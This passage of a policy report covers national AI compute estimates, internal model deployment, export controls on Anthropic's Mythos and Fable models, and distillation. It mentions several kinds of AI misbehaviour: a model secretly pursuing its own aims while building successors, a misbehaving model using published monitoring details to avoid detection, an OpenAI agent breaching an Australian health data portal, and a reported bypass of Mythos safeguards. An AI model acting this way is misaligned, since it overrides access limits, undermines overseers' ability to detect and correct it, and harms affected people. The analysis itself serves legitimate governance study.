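Outsiders can estimate a national stock from chip sales, but each unknown widens the range of the estimate. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China through smuggling by the end of 2025. Its median is 660,000, about a third of China's total compute. This implies a total of about 2 million, of which about 1.3 million came from legal imports and domestic factories. The table starts from the 1.3 million, and each later row adds an allowance to the row above. The allowances after the smuggled chips are illustrative assumptions.

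| Millions of H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Add smuggled chips (Epoch AI's range) | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Allow an error of 0.2 million in domestic output | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Remove retired and broken chips (10%, 5%, none) | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Add capacity rented abroad (0.1, 0.3, 0.5 million) | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

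The high estimate is more than two and a half times the low one. That gap overstates the uncertainty somewhat, because the errors are unlikely to all fall in the same direction. Epoch AI accounts for this by running many simulations with randomly drawn values for the uncertain figures and reporting the range that contains the middle 90% of the results.

Smuggled chips account for more than half of the spread. Epoch AI estimates their quantity from allegations about chips leaving legitimate supply chains and, separately, from evidence about their resale in China, and the two estimates largely overlap. Trade statistics published by China and Malaysia also suggest smuggling, though neither government intended them as evidence of it. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

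China's output of AI chips is uncertain because Huawei, its leading AI chipmaker, doesn't publish production figures. A US official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. His estimate was not neutral, because it supported his own department's export controls.

In a national stock of computing power that grows 2.5-fold each year, chips more than four years old supply under 3% of the total, so retiring all of them would barely change it. Retirement matters more in a country where purchases have slowed or heavy use has made chips fail early.

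Without an audit, the Chinese government may not know how much computing power the country has. Buyers of smuggled chips have little reason to report them to officials, and local governments may exaggerate the capacity of projects they have paid for. The US government may not have an exact figure for its own country either, because in 2025 Trump revoked the order on training runs, which would also have required companies to report the location and total computing power of large clusters.

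### What a declaration would involve

The nearest precedent for a declared stock is the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which took effect in February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Every six months, the two governments exchanged data on the numbers, types and locations of their missiles, launchers and bombers. Each missile had its own identification number. Each side had to notify the other when it moved or destroyed an item, and the two sent more than 25,000 such notices. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year. The two governments published the totals but kept most of the detail confidential.

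Warhead totals under New START depended on agreed counting rules, under which each heavy bomber counted as one warhead, although some could carry more than a dozen. A declaration of compute would need similar rules, for example on whether to measure chips' performance in 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic and whether to count a chip that a Chinese firm rents in Malaysia as Chinese.

Compute declarations would also need to be more frequent. The United States declared 1,420 deployed warheads in September 2022 and 1,419 the following March. A compute stock that grows 2.5-fold a year grows by 58% in six months, so governments would probably have to declare theirs at least every quarter. They could limit the work by declaring only sites above a certain size and listing each site's chips by type. They would also depend on firms for most of the data, whereas governments owned the missiles they declared.

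Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 and stopped sending data, but said it would stay within the treaty's limits. The United States withheld its own data in return, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. When he announced the suspension, Vladimir Putin complained that the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect them. The bases' locations were not secret, and he had other reasons to punish the United States, but the complaint shows how quickly a state can come to see a declared site as a target.

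A rival would also want to check the declared figures. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers two ways to locate compute. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to detect any removals. Governments could start this immediately, but it requires physical access to the sites. Alternatively, new chips could report their own locations by measuring how long signals take to travel to servers in known places. This method might reveal only a chip's general location, which would reduce the security risk, but the chips would need better protection against tampering than they have now.

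Scher and Thiergart think governments should concentrate on tracking chips through the supply chain instead of trying to detect secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips, whereas developers can increasingly train a model across several sites. The argument is persuasive for chips that have yet to be made but weaker for those already sold. Tracking has to begin with an accurate count, and Epoch AI's estimate suggests that hundreds of thousands of chips are already unaccounted for. Inspectors would have to find those chips before the count was of much use.

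The plan also assumes strong political will, as Scher and Thiergart acknowledge. China has reacted badly to location tracking. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had tracking or remote shutdown functions, and Nvidia said it did not. Chinese officials would probably be even more suspicious of chips that openly had such a function.

### Would a declaration expose the country to attack?

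Data centres are obvious wartime targets, but large ones are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips. Chinese and American intelligence agencies presumably know more than Epoch AI does. A list of the largest sites would therefore give a capable rival little that it couldn't find out itself.

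Disclosing what each site does would be much more dangerous than disclosing the national total. If a government said which buildings process military intelligence, a rival would know which ones to attack first. Governments also have reason to hide their *mobilisation capacity*, which is how much commercial compute they could take over in a war and how quickly. That depends on contracts, networks and legal powers that satellite images don't show. Security is therefore a strong reason to withhold the military share of the stock and plans to enlarge it. It is a weaker reason to withhold the national total, though a precise figure would help a rival decide how much to build.

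### Would it expose cloud firms?

Companies hold most of the relevant facts. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Pilz and colleagues found that firms advertise some of their systems but are often vague about the number and size of their largest ones, to avoid giving competitors information about their strategies.

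Even a national total can reveal a firm's confidential chip count. Suppose a country has two large cloud firms and its government announces a total of 500,000 chips. A firm that owns 300,000 then knows that its competitor has about 200,000. Statistical agencies have long withheld figures for industries that one or two firms dominate for this reason. The problem is less serious in the United States, where several large firms share the market. Delaying publication by a year would also help, since by then the figure would cover less than half of what the firms own.

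Customer lists are more sensitive. A cloud firm that disclosed which companies rented its chips, and how many each rented, would help competitors poach those customers and would show which developers were preparing large training runs. A declaration could leave out customers' names, but then it couldn't show how much capacity foreign firms were renting.

### Shortage and plenty in the export talks

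China has reasons to hide its total computing power whether it is high or low. If China were short of chips, the figure would show Washington that U.S. export controls were working and that Chinese firms would pay a great deal for relief from them. If it had plenty, the figure could persuade Washington that the controls were useless, but it could also reveal how many chips had arrived illegally and prompt stricter enforcement. As long as the total is uncertain, Chinese negotiators can call the controls futile while Chinese firms keep asking for chips.

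In December 2025 Trump said he would allow the sale of the H200, an Nvidia chip with the H100's speed and more memory, to approved customers in China. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, argues for keeping the controls and estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. In the worked estimate above, that many chips would more than double China's stock if the middle figure is right, and add about 80% if the high figure is right. American officials who knew the true total would have a much better idea of what a licence was worth to Beijing.

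The US government also has reason to be careful about publishing its own figures. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, H200 licensing policy requires showing that exports to China won't reduce the semiconductor capacity available to US customers. Evidence of a US shortage would therefore weaken the case for a licence. An administration that wanted to offer H200s in negotiations might prefer not to publish figures that critics in Congress could use against it.

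The newest controls apply to chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, filed a rule requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop firms from using data centres in third countries to avoid existing restrictions. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. Horinger has more than a hundred times that much computing power. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but US-headquartered recipients are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

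The office had previously advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its rules, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Chinese firms that rented chips abroad before the rule had less reason to hide it, but now any figure they disclose could help the US government decide whom to investigate.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the rule also requires American suppliers to keep records of the checks that foreign data centres make on who owns their customers. If a data centre doesn't provide enough information, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it. Malaysia's trade minister said the same month that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The American government may soon know more than the Chinese government does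 about what Chinese firms rent abroad. It will have little reason to share this information, because a published figure would show Chinese firms which of their arrangements it had missed.

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it. Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the American side of the AI talks with China, so the department that negotiates with China now also helps decide how much compute Chinese firms can rent. This doesn't prove that the administration intended the rule as a bargaining move. Each side would gain from knowing how badly the other needs a deal.

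Asking China to publish old figures would be a good test of the bargaining motive. Even if China's stock grew only as fast as world sales, its total at the end of 2024 would be less than a fifth of what it has now, and would be of little use to an attacker or a competitor. If China still refused to publish a breakdown by type of chip, it would probably be hiding how many chips got past export controls.

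## Unreleased models and models used only inside companies

A rival that knew how many chips a country had would still not know what its developers had built with them. Companies keep their most capable models internal for weeks or months before release, and some are never released. A few governments learn about these models through testing agreements and new reporting laws, but none of the five channels carries specific facts about them.

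### Five stages in a model's life

| Stage | What happens | What outsiders can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer's chips work out the model's weights | Satellites can see the data centre but not what it is training. A developer that plans to sell the model in Europe must notify the European Commission once it knows that training will pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| Internal testing | Staff measure what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold | Government institutes and private testers see what the developer agrees to show them |
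| Internal deployment | Staff use the model for real work, such as writing code | A state office in California receives summaries of the risks |
| Limited release | Chosen customers use the model | Those customers, and any governments they talk to, can see how it performs |
| Public release | Anyone can pay to use the model | Everyone can test it, including foreign intelligence services |

Companies can use a model internally while they are still developing it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff used its Mythos Preview model widely during the later stages of development. The company first set aside 24 hours to test whether the model would pursue aims its developers did not want.

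Most of what a developer hides about a model awaiting launch will come out within months. Other models will never go on sale, so no launch will end the secrecy. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which companies build to comply with any request and use in their own research. Outsiders can examine one only if the company gives them access. A developer may also release a model only to chosen users. Foreign governments then know that the model exists, but they can't use it, test it or search their own software for flaws with it.

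Companies often sell one version of a model and hold back another. Fable 5.2 is on general sale and only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. On one test of scientific work they scored 74.6% and 75.3%. A foreign intelligence service with a Fable account can therefore learn most of what Mythos can do outside the areas that the safeguards block. It would most like to know about those areas, mainly hacking and biology, and Anthropic publishes some of Mythos's scores there too.

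### Why companies may keep their best models

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect companies to keep more of their strongest systems to themselves. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a model that can do their work helps its owner build the next model faster. Selling it would give competitors the same help. They think some systems may only ever be used inside the company that built them.

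The report focuses on two dangers. A model that secretly pursued its own aims might help to build its successors without anyone noticing, and a company might gain enormous economic or political power before the government understood what it had built. One remedy the report proposes is *targeted transparency*, in which companies describe their internal systems' capabilities, tests and safeguards to cleared staff and the relevant government agencies. In return, the government might help the company with energy supplies and security. The home government would learn much more under this bargain, but a government that helps to guard a model is unlikely to share what it knows about the model with other governments.

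The evidence for their forecast is mixed. Developers rely heavily on their own models. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. But developers still sell models close to their best. Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale in June 2026, two months after it announced Mythos Preview. It blamed the delay on the risk of misuse by hackers, though a company holding a model back to beat its competitors would probably not say so.

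Charnock and colleagues think the usual definition of internal deployment is too narrow because it covers only models that nobody outside the company can use. They would include any model that does *privileged tasks*, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining the company's main computer systems. Their definition is a better guide to the risk of accidents, because a model that only answers customers' questions in public may have permission to start training runs inside the company. A foreign government that tests the public version can't see what the company lets the model do internally.

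### What developers must report

Kwon and Casper compared how American and European rules treat internal use. The table adds whether the authority that receives the information may pass it to another country.

| Rules | What the developer reports | Who receives it | Whether it may go abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Summaries every three months of catastrophic risks from internal use. Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The law lets officials pass reports to the federal government and names no foreign recipient |
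| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar summaries. Incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The office may pass reports to other governmental entities, which probably means American ones |
| The EU's Code of Practice, which developers sign to show that they comply with the AI Act | A general description of safety procedures. Serious incidents within 2 to 15 days. A detailed report on each model that goes on the market | The EU's AI Office | The AI Act allows exchanges with regulators in countries that have confidentiality arrangements with the EU |

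The two state laws also require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and to review their assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively". SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A developer's summary can therefore leave out the ordinary progress of its models, which a rival government would most like to know about.

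Internal models also change faster than the reports about them. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be much more capable, but if the company judged each change too small to matter, it does not have to submit an update. California receives only the company's summary of its assessments and has no independent means of checking it. Nuclear inspectors in the United States, by contrast, work on site with access to live monitoring data.

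A proposed federal law would let the US Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights. Officials could use that power only against a company they already knew to be covered, and they would have little reason to ask about a model used only inside the company.

The EU's position is less clear. Kwon and Casper conclude that the AI Office sees little of purely internal models, because detailed reports are due only when a model goes on the market. But they point out that a recital in the AI Act treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which can include the developer's own use. On that reading, many internal models would need a detailed report. The same recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product to others. A developer would argue that this covers a model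 that helps to write its successor, and nobody has yet tested that argument in court.

American developers that have signed the code already report to a foreign authority, but the California summaries stay in the United States. The federal government could probably get them by asking, so under this report's definition it is withholding them from other governments.

### What developers could disclose

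Charnock and colleagues suggest what companies should report in four categories, and consider how each disclosure could harm them.

Under *capabilities*, a company would report how its internal models differ from its public ones, how they score on tests of AI research, and what share of the computing power it uses to run models goes to internal ones. These disclosures would show outsiders how fast the company is automating its own research. They could also alert competitors to a new model before its launch or prompt them to race to catch up. The paper suggests telling regulators first, publishing after a short delay, and giving summaries instead of exact computing figures.

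*Usage* covers the tasks the models do, how long they work without a person steering them, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Disclosing this could show competitors how the company works or alarm the public at how little supervision there is. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing general descriptions and giving the details to trusted outsiders.

For *safety mitigations*, the paper distinguishes training that shapes a model's behaviour from systems that detect misbehaviour. A company can describe the training fairly safely, but it should send the details of its monitoring through secure channels, because an attacker or a misbehaving model could use published details to avoid detection.

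The last category, *governance*, includes prohibited uses, the number of staff with access, and how the company reviews its rules. Disclosing these facts would mostly be embarrassing rather than dangerous. The paper warns that having to publish them might discourage a company from examining its own practices closely, and suggests confidential reviews.

The proposals cover sharing information with the public, independent evaluators and regulators, but not with foreign governments. A rival government would value the information differently than a competing firm would. The firm would see the share of computing power devoted to internal research as a business secret, while the government could use it to judge how quickly another country's AI is improving. A list of prohibited uses would give that government almost no information of military value.

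Charnock and colleagues prioritise four disclosures that they think would place little burden on companies. Three are about control: which bad behaviour the company watches for and how it would respond, what safeguards it uses, and how much of the training process people review. The fourth is a broad account of where internal models are more capable than public ones. Foreign governments would want this account most, but they would probably be slowest to give their own in return.

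Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to check such reports, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a false statement would remain on the record. That seems optimistic, since a false statement would be exposed only if an accident or a leak revealed the truth. An assessment by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, is better evidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, so companies are evidently willing to show these models to some outsiders.

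### The Australian health portal

These rules offer little to a foreign government such as Australia's, which announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If nobody died or was injured, the breach would probably not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53, unless the agent had also deceived OpenAI in a way that pointed to a much greater danger. If it did count, OpenAI would have to report it to California officials, who have no duty to tell the Australian government. The EU's code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but those reports go to the AI Office, and Australia is not a member of the EU.

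That leaves the Australian government dependent on its own investigators, on OpenAI or on a warning from the US government. The company may not be the first to know, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. An account of such a breach therefore needs separate dates for when the agent got in, when the company realised, and when it told the victim, so that readers can distinguish secrecy from poor monitoring.

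If the agent ran on a model that anyone can buy, Australian officials could open an account and try to reproduce what it did. They could also ask whether a customer had given it instructions, which OpenAI might be able to tell from its logs. If it ran on an internal model, officials would have to rely on OpenAI's description, and the model might have had fewer safeguards than any on sale.

### Who could use Mythos

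Mythos is the best-documented case of a government controlling who could use a model. In early April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. All the launch partners Anthropic named, including Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, were American. US officials were negotiating to use the model in federal agencies while the government tried to blacklist the company as a supply chain risk, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

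By the end of April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to its Mythos model, on grounds of security and computing capacity. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, puts the number of companies at 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* puts it at 70, probably because it leaves out the 50 that already had the model. On 2 June Anthropic nevertheless announced an expansion to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says this followed several weeks of close work with its partners and the US government.

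A week later Anthropic released two versions of a newer model: Fable 5 for the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

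*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 19 June that the American firms Dragos and Cisco still had the earlier preview after the order, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had lost access. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff to use Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

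The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 went first to American organisations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said the company was still coordinating with the government about international partners. In late November the newest version, Mythos 5.2, was still open only to organisations that Anthropic had vetted.

Lutnick used a power that lets his department tell a single company, by confidential letter, that it now needs an export licence, as Harvard Law Review explains. The letter became public when Bloomberg published it on 16 June. If Anthropic had been able to block only its foreign users and nobody had leaked the letter, allied governments might have lost access to the model without an official explanation.

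### Security, commerce or bargaining?

Officials gave several reasons for the June order. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. An administration official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that another company had claimed to have bypassed the safeguards, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems.

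The official's most persuasive reason for keeping out even friendly governments is that a government can secure its own systems first. Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software within about two months. Anyone with the same model could find many of the same flaws and exploit them until the owners installed repairs. Anthropic says that checking, reporting and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them. A government that gives its own defenders the model first gains time for this work, but only until others have comparable models. Anthropic expected many other companies to have them within 6 to 12 months.

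The cyber defence argument is weaker when applied to allies, because they use much of the same software. An unrepaired flaw in a European power company's control system also endangers American firms that depend on that company. ENISA's work is defensive, so cutting it off protected very little. An allied intelligence service is a harder case, since it might keep a flaw secret for its own use, and the US government could not easily tell.

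A more general kind of *lead time* comes from knowing what a model can do before others do. If American officials learn in March that a model due in June can plan a complex cyber attack, they have three months to prepare or to find military uses for it. They may not want to share this even with an ally that would also benefit, because a leak could shorten their lead. This reason for secrecy ends when the model goes on sale, so it lasts indefinitely for a model that is never sold.

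Developers keep launch plans secret because a competitor that knew a new model's release date and abilities could bring its own launch forward or cut its prices. Governments learn these plans when they test models before release, and keep them secret partly so that developers will continue to cooperate. But this secrecy, too, loses its value on launch day, and it can't explain the June order, because both models were already out.

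A government that controls the list can also use access to reward countries that cooperate with it and remind the others what they are missing. The White House's resistance to wider access in April, the revocable list and the priority for American organisations all fit this motive. But there is no public evidence that Washington asked any foreign government for something in return. If the order was a bargaining move, the other party was an American company, Anthropic, which made concessions. It promised earlier and wider access for government testers, quick warnings about ways around its safeguards, and computing power for government research.

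Haste may explain the order better than any of these motives. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no such review was required. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the order relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, and that using that rule to require licences for every foreign person worldwide was unprecedented.

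Anthropic also disputes that the reported bypass was dangerous. It says every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one working demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but it also says the government's own testers at CAISI judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government restored access after 18 days. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick said the government had spent that time making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the reported technique. Neither Lutnick's account nor Anthropic's shows that the government had finished hardening its own systems before it restored access.

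### Planning for the worst

The main objection to this secrecy is that rivals will assume the worst. Chinese officials can test the models that American companies sell, but not the ones they haven't released. Suppose that, on some agreed measure, the best models double in ability every four months. An internal model two months ahead of the public ones would be about 1.4 times as capable, and one twelve months ahead would be eight times as capable. A Chinese planner who can't tell which is true may prepare for the larger gap by spending more on AI, stealing more technology or cutting safety tests short. American planners face the same problem with Chinese laboratories.

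If the gap is two months, Washington could reassure Beijing by saying so. If it is twelve, saying so would confirm Beijing's fears and perhaps speed up its programme, so silence is safer. But a country with a large lead could also claim a small one, so Beijing would have no reason to believe the reassurance. An outside assessor with access to the models, as METR had, could make the claim more believable, if Beijing trusted an American organisation's assessment.

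Companies also reduce the uncertainty without government help. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and published its test results while almost nobody could use it, so Beijing knew roughly what the model could do. The objection is stronger for models that no company has announced.

The June order may have increased the fear. Fearon argued that a claim of strength becomes believable when the claimant must sacrifice something to make it. The order shut down a leading American product and angered allies, which a government would seem unlikely to do over an ordinary model. Chinese planners could reasonably have concluded that Fable and Mythos were more dangerous than their published scores suggested. If Anthropic's account of the bypass is right, the planners would have been preparing for a threat that the order had exaggerated.

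## Training methods, data and model weights

Anthropic's published test results showed Beijing roughly what Mythos Preview could do, but not how Anthropic had made it. The term "training secrets" covers algorithmic methods, training data, engineering know-how and model weights. These leak in different ways and lose their value at different rates.

### What there is to keep secret

An algorithmic method, such as a new way to arrange a model's network or to reward good answers, usually takes only a few pages to describe, so it leaks easily through papers, conference conversations and hiring. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering, and did not explain how it had trained it. Only about four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, with a paper describing its training, though OpenAI may have known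 more than DeepSeek worked out.

Much training data is text that anybody can copy from the web. Developers keep secret which sources they chose, how they filtered them, and which examples they paid experts to write. Data suppliers know part of this, and some work for several developers at once. Court cases reveal more. Writers who sued Anthropic learned that it had downloaded millions of pirated books, and the company agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Models also sometimes repeat passages from their training data, so outsiders can recover fragments by prompting them. A competitor could copy a list of websites in weeks, but records of how millions of customers use a product are harder to recreate and may stay valuable for years.

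Engineering know-how is harder to write down. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions during one 54-day period of training Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 chips. Engineers who have worked on such a run know which faults matter and how to restart quickly, and they take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. California, home to most American frontier developers, does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Some know-how is stored in files. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing documents about the company's AI chips and data centre software. Technical details go out of date as chips change, but general experience stays useful for longer.

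A model's weights are one large file, held by its developer and sometimes by cloud companies that run the model. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights at two bytes each, so the file is about 810 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. In 2023 Meta sent the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Someone who steals the weights gets a working model but not the data or code needed to build its successor. The weights lose most of their commercial value once somebody publishes an equally good model. They can stay useful to an attacker for longer, because anyone who has them can search in private for inputs that defeat the model's safeguards, and those inputs may work for as long as customers use the model.

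In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) argues that governments should treat the most dangerous models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. He cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI that describes an attack that reconstructed a small model's architecture from its hardware's power consumption. The report also suggests that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to American weights. Arnold mentions the Google case but no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. His proposal suits weights, which are files a company can secure, but would work less well for methods, which other researchers may discover independently, as DeepSeek's paper showed.

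### Copying a model from its answers

A competitor can also obtain some of a model's ability by using it. In *distillation*, a strong "teacher" model answers many questions, and developers train a weaker "student" model to produce similar answers. If the teacher's answers include its reasoning, the student can learn that too.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text), the total would be 200 billion, a little over 1% of the roughly 15 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B. That is far too little to replace the main training run, but developers can use it in the final stages of training, when a small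 amount of good data can greatly improve a model's coding or reasoning. Distillation therefore passes on some of the benefit of a developer's methods and expert data without revealing the methods or the weights.

In a White House memo of 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, in The New Indian Express, reports that China's foreign ministry called the claims groundless. That week a House committee unanimously backed a bill to identify and punish the companies responsible.

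The NSA, CISA and FBI made the fullest official accusation in September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, partly through resellers known as "transfer stations" that disguised where the requests came from. The agencies thought the Chinese government "likely" knew about the extraction.

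Some of the agencies' claims are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until that August. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for a later model, in which case the agencies only got the dates wrong. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, released in July 2026. Because of the June shutdown, Fable 5 had been on sale for only about three days before July. Moonshot could have added the data late in training, but it had very little time.

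The agencies also claim, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. The scale shows that the companies found distillation useful, but they could have used it heavily without needing it. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), written a few months earlier by a supporter of sanctions, conceded that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular laboratory. Better evidence came in November, when a person familiar with Z.AI's plans told Reuters that stronger safeguards against distillation had helped delay the company's next flagship model. Moonshot attributes K3's gains to original changes in its architecture.

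A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry replied on 9 September that distillation was a neutral and common practice and that American companies distil Chinese models too. The spokesperson threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). In July the ministry had accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" over similar US threats, according to AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026).

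The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic accepts that it can be legitimate. The comparison with American companies is weaker, because Chinese developers often publish their weights under licences that allow others to build on them, whereas the American agencies are complaining about customers who broke the terms of use and hid who they were. Those breaches could still be a matter for a commercial court rather than the NSA. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that American officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The regulators said they were open to acting where the conduct amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

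In the September advisory, the agencies also disclosed a defence by recommending that American developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The six companies could read this recommendation, which may help them detect altered answers. It may also make them distrust data they have already collected, which would help the developers more than keeping the method secret.

### How a firm's secret becomes a state's

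A government can control a company's secret without knowing it. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, unless the weights were already public. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it was rescinding the rule. In June 2026 it instead used a confidential letter to control access to Anthropic's models.

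By contrast, China's commerce and science ministries proposed on 16 October 2026 to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export control list. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies would need a licence to export a leading model's weights, source code, architecture, training techniques or key checkpoints (copies saved partway through training). The rule would cover any model that used at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, has at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), or ranks in the world's top ten on any of several measures. When ChinaTalk wrote, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the computing threshold, but four had reached the parameter threshold.

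The draft would also restrict exports of model weights according to the sensitivity of their training data. According to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订* (2026), companies could not export models trained on what China classes as "core data", and would need a licence to export those trained on "important data", even if the data stayed in China. One exemption covers models in which important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the total, provided they meet other safety conditions.

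In mid-November the licensing rules were still a draft, but a registration requirement had applied since the day of the announcement. Companies must register before they sell the listed technologies abroad, license them to foreign users or pass control of them to a foreign owner. ChinaTalk thinks Beijing wants the data to help it decide what to license. The government will also learn more about who is transferring which technologies, and could choose whether to share that information.

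The draft rules are surprisingly lenient towards openness. In answers to reporters that the Chinese technology site IT之家 reprinted, the commerce ministry said that developers wishing to publish their technology could get automatic licences, and that the rules would not cover technology already in the public domain or the sale of access to a model over the internet. A state mainly afraid that a rival would learn from Chinese weights would hardly make them easy to publish. The rules seem mostly to protect the parts that Chinese developers usually keep back, such as training code and data, and the ownership of the companies.

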